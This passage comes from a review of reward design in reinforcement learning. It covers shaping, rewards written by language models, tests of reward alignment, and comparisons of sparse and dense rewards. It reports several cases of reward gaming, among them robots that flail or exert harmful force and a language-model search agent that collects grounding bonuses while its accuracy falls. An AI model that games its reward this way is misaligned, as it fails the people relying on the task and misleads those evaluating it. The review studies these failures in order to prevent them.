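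| Tolerance of risk | The return favors risks that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | A trained agent keeps doing something undesirable that raises its return |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome people care about, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same damage, such as a collision penalty and repair costs |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's results |
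| Incomplete description | A paper omits parts of the problem, such as the discount factor |

At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail was guaranteed to preserve the best policy. To check how the rewards ranked outcomes, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both returns gave the crash a higher return.

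The check on risk compares staying parked with a gamble. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when the probability of success p satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. This reward would favor driving even if nearly one trip in six ended in a crash. By this measure, none of the nine published rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, although one of the nine was for a racing game.

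If the penalty for crashes is high, an agent that drives badly may learn never to move, so designers have a reason to keep it low. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the correct penalty in the true reward but training with a smaller one that rises to the full value as the agent improves. They consider trial and error acceptable for such temporary terms, and when an agent's behavior shows the designer that the reward doesn't match the goal. They warn that designers often tune a reward on short runs and then train for much longer, so the reward may be overfit to the length of the trial runs as well as to the algorithm.

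### Language models that write rewards

Language models now do part of this trial and error. In Eureka, an early example, a language model writes several rewards as code, a program trains a policy with each, and the model revises the reward whose policy scored best. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight rewards led to success rates from 0% to 89%. Differences that large are unlikely to be seed noise, but when the best candidates score close together, Eureka, like a human designer, may pick one that came out ahead by chance.

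*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. Most generated eight rewards in each of five rounds, so one search trained 40 policies. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and recombines them, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately, such as showing the model the environment's source code or asking it to explain its design. Only four clearly helped:

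- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last one
- giving the model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation

With 30 tests at the 95% level, chance alone would produce about one apparent benefit, so one of the four may not be real.

Designing the method by trial and error can also lead to overfitting. The researchers built their own method by trying 24 combinations of choices on four tasks. It then beat the method it started from across all 21 tasks, and a variant that ranked rewards by the benchmark's score came first overall. When the researchers left out every task they had used during development, a test most human designers skip, the method and its variant still took the top two places.

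Robots could still score high without doing what people wanted. Of 67 policies for simulated humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the robots flailed their way forward, and two raters judged all nine policies unnatural. The raters were co-authors of the paper, but the researchers also wrote two simple programs that earned similar rewards by hopping backward or rocking in place, which shows that the benchmark's reward was flawed. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

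In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted how often automatically written rewards fail. They examined rewards that Eureka and a later system, URDP, wrote for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands.

| System | Rewards that gave no useful signal | Rewards that the agent gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

When the reward gave no useful signal, both the training reward and the success rate stayed near zero. One such reward, for lifting a pot, included a term for how fast the pot was rising, which fluctuated so much that the agent learned nothing. When the agent gamed the reward, the training reward was high but the agent failed the task. An agent that was supposed to open a pair of scissors held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward for it. In both systems, rewards with no useful signal were at least twice as common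 as gamed rewards.

To avoid these failures, Yang and colleagues trained policies on 14 tasks with many weightings of the reward terms and estimated which terms affect success. They gave these estimates to a language model, which then wrote rewards for six new tasks without revising them. The average success rate was 85%, compared with 9% when the model had to guess which terms matter. The model still wrote 16 rewards for each task, so picking the best could bring back the selection effect.

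### Treating a bad reward as a bug

A designer who knows why a reward failed may need fewer tries than one who only knows its score. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with gridworlds such as DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach an exit. A language model writes a reward, and a program trains an agent with it for 500 attempts at the task. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the added reward may be too weak. The language model can revise the reward up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 attempts.

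In one case, the language model set a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected the bonus and succeeded about 5% of the time. The warning was meant for cases like this. The table shows the average success rates over ten runs for DoorKey and KeyCorridor, a similar task in a corridor with rooms.

| Reward used in training | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
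| Language model, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised after seeing only the scores | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised with scores and a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revised with scores, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by hand | 100% | 29.2% |

Most of the improvement over seeing only the scores came from the general list. The specific warnings may have added a little, but the difference was within the margin of error. In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave each of three language models the list and a complete description of the environment before its first attempt. Revision then changed the success rate by −6 to +16 points across the three models and both tasks. None of the six changes was significant after correction for multiple tests.

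Results from a single batch of runs can also mislead, as they do on KeyCorridor. The table reports 86.7%, but repeats of nominally the same procedure, with three to five runs each, gave 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. Someone comparing two methods could easily mistake a difference this large for progress.

Picking the reward with the best results works better when more of the variation in results comes from the rewards. Wang and colleagues trained agents with every combination of five rewards and five seeds. On DoorKey, the choice of reward explained about 96% of the variance in success, so a reward that scores higher there is probably better. Picking the best of three rewards after short trial runs raised the success rate from 58% to 92%. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the choice of reward explained only about 7% of the variance, so most of the top reward's lead would be luck. Both variance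 estimates are uncertain, and the interval for Hopper runs from 0% to 63%.

The warnings can be wrong. Hopper has no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and reported reward hacking after every trial. In response, the language model removed terms that had been helping. Training longer with the robot's ordinary reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 from revising the reward over the same total number of attempts.

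### Checking a reward before training

Judging a reward by training an agent with it is slow, and the result depends on the training algorithm. A designer can instead collect recorded attempts and check whether the reward ranks them as a person would. CARD, one of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, skips training with a reward if it fails to score earlier successes above earlier failures. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on a real robot, using 25 successful and 25 failed human-controlled attempts at each of three tasks. Their rewards scored the successful attempt higher in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards that a language model wrote without help.

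Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extend the idea from success and failure to any ranking. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau. Someone who knows the task compares pairs of attempts, the program calculates the return of each attempt under the proposed reward, and the coefficient is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

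P is the number of pairs that have the same order by return as in the person's judgment, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment.

Their example uses the same returns as the driving gamble above: 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, for an expected return of 4. This policy ranks above staying parked by expected return, but most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% risk of a crash. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so P is 5, Q is 1 and the coefficient is 4/6, or about 0.67.

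Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, provided that the attempts in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states and that the task has no time limit. The attempts need to show varied behavior, since a flaw can stay hidden if none of them exposes it. In the gridworld with food and water, the coefficient from 12 well-chosen attempts correlated strongly with the one from 1,200.

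Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for this gridworld. The practitioners picked the reward that led to better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 attempts. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a diagram of the rankings as well. The researchers judged the rewards with three algorithms and many settings to avoid favoring one algorithm. However, they generated the expert's ranking from the task metric, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make.

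In a second study from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 other practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, which is harder than choosing between two finished rewards. All of them could see the returns for pairs of attempts that an expert had compared, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained with the rewards from these six landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. These six also found the work less demanding, though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

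These groups are very small. The five people without the coefficient could average 20% with the reported standard error of 0.20 only if one of them had a success rate near 100% and the other four had rates near 0%. A second person with a rate near 100% would have doubled the group's average.

Since adjusting weights by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also let a program learn the reward. The coefficient changes in jumps when two attempts swap places, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation, the average of

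y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two attempts, y is 1 if the expert preferred the first and −1 otherwise, and α controls how sharply the function changes. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, one mislabeled pair can do only limited harm. The usual loss for training on comparisons keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the order opposite to the label. In three simulated control tasks, the new method matched or outperformed the usual one.

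A high coefficient does not guarantee that an agent can learn from the reward. For example, a reward given only for success ranks every success above every failure, but an untrained agent may succeed too rarely to learn from it.

EPIC, another way to judge rewards without training, has a similar limit. It measures the distance between a reward and a trusted reference reward after removing potential-based shaping. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the automatically written rewards were much closer than random ones to the benchmarks' own rewards, but further revision mostly did not bring them closer. The distance also had almost no correlation with how well the trained policies scored. Such measures can help designers reject a reward that ranks behavior wrongly, but they still have to train agents to find out which of the remaining rewards the agents learn best from.

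A designer who adjusts a reward's eight weights more than 40 times against a small set of ranked attempts may overfit the weights to those attempts. It is safer to keep some of the attempts aside for a final check.

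## Comparisons of simple and complex rewards on the same task

Verma changed a search agent's reward several times while keeping its task the same. The agent stalled under a simple reward and got worse under a more complex one.

### A search agent that stalled and then got worse

Verma trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search tool, at first rewarding only correct final answers. The model's score climbed and then leveled off around step 2,000, below that of Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters. The model often answered from memory instead of searching.

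Verma then switched to F1, a measure of word overlap that gives partial credit. If the right answer is "Paris" and the agent writes "Paris France", half of the agent's words are right and it has included every word of the right answer, so the F1 is 0.67. Fewer groups of answers had identical rewards and the plateau rose somewhat, but the agent still answered from memory.

The next reward therefore added four terms for the agent's behavior:

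reward = F1 + w₁ · grounding − w₂ · cost − w₃ · redundancy − w₄ · invalid actions

Grounding measures how far the retrieved text supports the answer. The three penalties are for the number of searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed tool calls.

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on an average of 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. About 88% of the answers counted as grounded, and the agent made only about one query per question, so it was collecting the bonus and avoiding the penalties while getting fewer answers right. At step 1,302, training collapsed as answers reached the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

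### The correctness gate

Verma's remedy was to multiply the behavior terms by a factor that depends on correctness. If B is the total of the four terms, the new reward is

reward = F1 + g(F1) · B, with g(F1) = F1 / (1 + e^−F1)

| F1 | Gate g(F1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 |
| 0.7 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.731 |

Suppose one answer is wrong but well grounded, with an F1 of 0 and a B of 0.4, and another is partly right, with an F1 of 0.3 and a B of 0. Under the plain sum, the wrong answer's reward is 0.4 and the partly right answer's is 0.3. The gate lowers the wrong answer's reward to 0 and leaves the other at 0.3.

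The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer earns 0 whether it follows one search or 20 duplicate searches, so on questions it cannot answer, the agent has no reason to search sparingly or format its tool calls properly. Large penalties can also make a correct answer score worse than a wrong one. A fully correct answer earns 1 + 0.731 · B, which is negative if B is below −1.37. Applying the penalties to wrong answers too would solve the first problem, but the agent could then once again raise its reward without getting more answers right.

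In groups of completely wrong answers, every answer gets 0, so the rewards are identical again. Verma warns that the gate cannot help an agent that almost never succeeds, and recommends starting with supervised training, partial credit or easier questions.

The advantage of this smooth gate over a hard switch is that it gives partial credit, so a half-right answer earns slightly more with good grounding than without it. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but policy gradient methods never differentiate the reward, and F1 changes in jumps as words are added or removed.

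### Other explanations for the search agent's results

The reward was only one cause of the original plateau. The agent also had too few turns to finish questions that require several searches. When Verma raised the limit to four turns, accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 points with no change to the reward.

The measured decline under the five-term reward is also uncertain. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, so each dataset's score has a margin of error of about 16 points. When Verma tested the best version of the agent on 500 questions per dataset, its score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 66.7% to 55.6%. Two of the larger evaluations gave the same model averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not found out why. This 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point drop that Verma attributes to reward hacking.

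Later runs gave different results for the two rewards. An agent trained on F1 alone made far too many searches and collapsed by about step 600. One trained on the plain sum did worse than with the gate but did not collapse, so a plain sum does not always lead to collapse. Verma also planned runs that each removed a single term, but one ran out of memory, Verma paused another, and a third had not started, so the experiments do not show whether five terms were too many.

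It is unclear how much the gate improved the final agent. The agent averages 28.2% across six benchmarks on Verma's scorecard, compared with 33.9% for the smaller Search-R1. Two of the scores, 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on NQ, are the same as those Verma reports for an earlier run, which continued from step 2,000 with a better description of the search tool. The scorecard may therefore not measure the gate's effect at all. Verma also reports no repeats with other random seeds for the search agent. The case is a useful example of how a sum of terms can go wrong, but weak evidence for the rule of thumb.

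### Sparse rewards that matched or beat dense ones

Studies with more runs often favor the simpler reward. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated two-jointed robot arm to move its fingertip to a target, with 30 runs for each of three rewards.

| Reward | What the arm receives | When an attempt ends |
|---|---|---|
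| Guiding | +1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum time | −1 on every step | When the fingertip reaches the target and has almost stopped |

The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also gave the most variable learning curves. But after training, the minimum-time policies reached a large target about three times as fast as the others, and a small target about twice as fast. They also stayed inside the target longer. Even when Vasan and colleagues scored all policies by the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies did about as well as those trained on it with the large target, and better with the small one.

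Sparsity alone cannot explain this result, because the contact reward is also sparse and its policies were slower. The three setups also end attempts differently, and only one requires the arm to stop. One possible explanation is that speed matters little in the long fixed attempts. Under the contact reward, an arm that reaches the target after 20 steps and stays there earns 980, and one that needs 60 steps earns 940, only 4% less. Under the minimum-time reward, the returns are −20 and −60, so the same difference of 40 is a much larger share of the return.

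The minimum-time reward works only if the untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues counted these hits over 20,000 steps and found that more hits led to better learning. For their experiments on real robots, they aimed for at least ten. Their algorithm stores the latest 100,000 steps and learns from random batches of 256, so at ten hits per 20,000 steps, the store holds about 50 hits and about one batch in eight contains one. Four different robots then learned to reach goals from camera images within two to three hours each.

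The designer can raise the number of hits by changing how long the robot tries before it restarts from a new position. If this time is too short, the robot rarely gets far enough, and if it is too long, the robot may get stuck somewhere useless. This adjustment doesn't alter the task, because the step count continues across restarts until the robot reaches the goal.

The crystal-turning agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* gave a closer match between dense and sparse rewards. Its sparse reward was −1 per step, and its dense reward at step t was

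100 · (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀ √t)

where dₜ is the angle between the crystal and the nearest target orientation. Both versions added 100 for reaching the target. Over five runs each, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end. OpenAI's agent for Dota, by contrast, ended below its shaped counterpart when it learned from wins and losses alone.

The dense reward in the crystal task resembles potential-based shaping, but dividing by √t removes the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose the crystal starts 40 degrees from the target and the agent turns it 10 degrees at a time. Turning toward the target on the first step earns 25 and turning back on the second loses 17.7, so the round trip gains 7.3. But it also delays all later progress, which then earns less. The agent earns 69.6 before the final bonus if it goes straight to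 the target and 55.6 if it makes the round trip first, so the dense reward happened to be safe here despite lacking a general guarantee.

### Sensible rewards with very different results

Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, compared seven rewards that all seem reasonable. Four were for Connector, a puzzle in which ten agents draw paths across a grid without crossing each other:

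- a bonus of 1 for each agent that connects its two endpoints, and a penalty of 0.03 per step until then
- minus each agent's distance from its endpoint
- the bonus for connecting, without the penalty
- a reward only when all ten agents are connected at once

The other three were for a simulated battle between two teams. All three rewarded winning, and two added points either for damage or for each enemy killed.

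Performance depended strongly on the choice of reward. It differed far more between the best and worst rewards than between goal descriptions in Osman and colleagues' own method, which learns without a reward. This method trains a network to judge which actions lead toward a chosen goal, then uses the network's estimates to calculate advantages. It matched or outperformed PPO with hand-written dense rewards on 12 of 18 tasks.

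The comparison shows that small choices matter, but it doesn't test complexity alone, because the four Connector rewards differ in density, number of terms and how often an untrained team can earn them. The PPO settings also came from earlier work and may have suited the standard reward best. In Booth and colleagues' gridworld, the rankings changed with such settings. Learning without a reward still requires design. In a task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the goal description was a progress score built from distances, which is much like a dense reward.

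One of the study's smaller comparisons tested PPO on four gridworld tasks with a reward of 1 for success. Adding two penalties of 0.01, one per step and one for hitting a wall, did not change final performance.

### Dense rewards that teach badly

Rewards of the same density can lead to very different learning speeds. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, call a reward correct if the policy the designer wants is optimal under it. They generated about 10 million random rewards for a small grid with a goal and a lava square, and 5,000 were correct. Over 10,000 steps, Q-learning agents trained with the correct rewards differed widely in how often they preferred the right action, although all would eventually learn the same policy.

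Sowerby and colleagues explain the differences with two measures. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A larger gap makes the best action easier to recognize despite errors in the agent's estimates. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor at which the desired policy is still optimal. If this discount is low, the agent can choose well without looking far ahead.

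A row of 60 states with the goal at the far end shows how the action gap depends on the reward. The goal is 59 moves away, the discount factor is 0.95, and a wasted first move delays the agent by one step. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, this delay costs

0.95⁵⁹ × (1 − 0.95) ≈ 0.0024

With a penalty of 1 per move instead, the delay adds one more penalty at the end, which lowers the return by 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. This action gap is 20 times larger than with the goal reward, although both rewards have a single term. The agent also learned faster with the penalty, which made its initial value estimates of 0 optimistic and so encouraged it to explore. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would give the same action gap, but the agent would still have nothing to learn from until it first reached the goal.

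Sowerby and colleagues then added a subgoal at every third state in this row. When each subgoal gave −0.7 instead of the usual −1, the reward was correct, but the agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals. When the subgoal rewards increased toward the goal, the agent learned much faster than when they were all equal.

They also tried two rewards with a separate value for every state. The first, which a program had optimized, had a subjective discount of only 0.21 and worked well. The second had an action gap close to zero, and the agent learned much worse. The two rewards are equally dense and have the same number of values, so neither property explains the difference in learning.

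### Informative rewards with few rewarded states

A designer may want an informative reward that is still simple enough for a person to check. EXPRD, a method in Devidze's thesis, uses optimization to search for the most informative reward that is nonzero in at most B states besides the goal and whose optimal policies are also optimal for the original task.

To measure informativeness, the program compares the best action with each worse action a in each state s. Let δ*(s, a) be the long-run loss from choosing a under the original reward, and let δₕ(s, a) be the loss that already shows up in the new reward within h steps. The measure is

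I = −Σ max(0, δ*(s, a) − δₕ(s, a))

where the sum runs over states, worse actions and several values of h, from 1 to 32 in the experiments. If the agent is ten steps from the only reward, good and bad actions both earn 0 over the next four steps. δ₄ is then 0, and the whole long-run loss counts against the reward. The highest possible value of I is 0, which potential-based shaping reaches if the potential is the optimal value. But that reward is dense and hard for a person to read.

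EXPRD adds rewarded states one at a time. At each step, it chooses the state that raises I the most and recalculates the best reward values. Devidze tested it on a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 for leaving through an exit in the corner. The discount factor was 0.95, and each result was an average of 40 runs.

For comparison, Devidze wrote a reward by hand that gave +1 for the best action and −1 for any other in five important states, such as doorways. Agents trained with it learned poor policies. They could, for example, walk through a doorway and back again, collecting 1 on every second move. Repeated forever, this is worth

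1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3

which is more than the discounted 10 at the exit. When EXPRD chose the values for the same five states, the agents learned the task. With only three states that it had picked itself, EXPRD did about as well. The number and location of the rewarded states had therefore not caused the failure.

In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key before going to a goal. It did not learn with the original reward but learned well with an EXPRD reward on five states of a simplified version of the task. The EXPRD reward included a large value for picking up the key.

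Like shaping with the ideal potential, EXPRD requires a designer who already knows the optimal policy. Devidze intends it for uses such as educational games, where a teacher who knows the solution wants to guide a human learner with a few understandable rewards.

### Starting with a dense reward and switching to a sparse one

Another way to manage the trade-off is to start training with a dense reward and then switch to a sparse one. The dense reward helps the agent reach its first successes, and the sparse reward determines what it finally learns.

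*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with programming puzzles based on an old video game about sorting robots by the colored tapes they carry. For example, a program might have to accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colors. The puzzles use an invented programming language, so models cannot have seen solutions before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the chosen puzzles in 128 attempts each.

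Sun and colleagues compared three ways to train it with GRPO:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Progress stops after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed, then the all-or-nothing reward | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

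Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when every program fails, but a program can earn much of it without solving the puzzle. If half of the test tapes contain the right sequence, a program that accepts every tape passes half of the tests.

The warm-up needs to produce only a few complete solutions. Each training step used 48 puzzles, with a group of 16 answers for each. If 0.5% of answers are fully correct, a group has about a 7.7% chance of containing at least one, so three or four groups per step give the model something to learn from. At 0.01%, such a group would appear only about once in 13 steps. After the switch, only the few complete solutions get a reward, even if other programs pass most of the tests.

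Someone who stopped the run after 400 steps with the sparse reward would have mistaken this delay for failure. Sun and colleagues report the same sudden rise with other models and problem types, but the method depends on a source of partial credit that leads toward real solutions.

A curriculum can also produce early successes by changing the starting situations instead of the reward. In *Autonomous Diffractometry*, some agents began with crystals tilted by at most 15 degrees on two axes. The program widened this range by 15 degrees whenever the success rate over the last 3,000 attempts exceeded 90%, until the range reached 90 degrees. For two less symmetric types of crystal, these agents eventually needed fewer turns than agents trained on the full range from the start. Both groups had the dense reward, so the experiment does not show whether a curriculum could replace it.

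### Is there a best level of complexity?

If the rule of thumb is right, performance should be highest at some medium level of complexity. None of these studies tests this by raising a reward's complexity step by step while keeping its other properties fixed.

Simple and complex rewards are hard to compare partly because extra terms affect the agent only if they change the rewards it receives, for example by adding information, noise or a way to earn reward without doing the task. A designer can split any reward into ten terms by dividing it by ten and adding the result ten times, but the agent still receives the same numbers and learns the same way. A study that held those numbers fixed would find no effect of complexity on the agent, although a longer formula could still lead the designer to make more mistakes.

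Sowerby and colleagues generated a series of rewards for the grid with the lava square, each designed for a different subjective discount, and found that learning was best at an intermediate discount. The number of terms cannot explain this peak, because every reward had the same three terms, for a step, the goal and the lava. The researchers suggest that an intermediate discount protects the agent from relying too much on uncertain long-range estimates.

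The studies of rubric size come closest to testing the effect of the number of reward terms, but their results conflict. The RubricRL image generator improved with extra criteria only up to a point, which fits the rule, but in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, medium-sized rubrics mostly did worse than the smallest ones. In both studies, a longer rubric also changed what the reward measured.

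EXPRD gives a theoretical reason to doubt that there must be a peak. If the designer allows more rewarded states, every reward that was possible before is still possible, so the highest achievable informativeness cannot fall. EXPRD limits the number of rewarded states to keep the reward readable for people.
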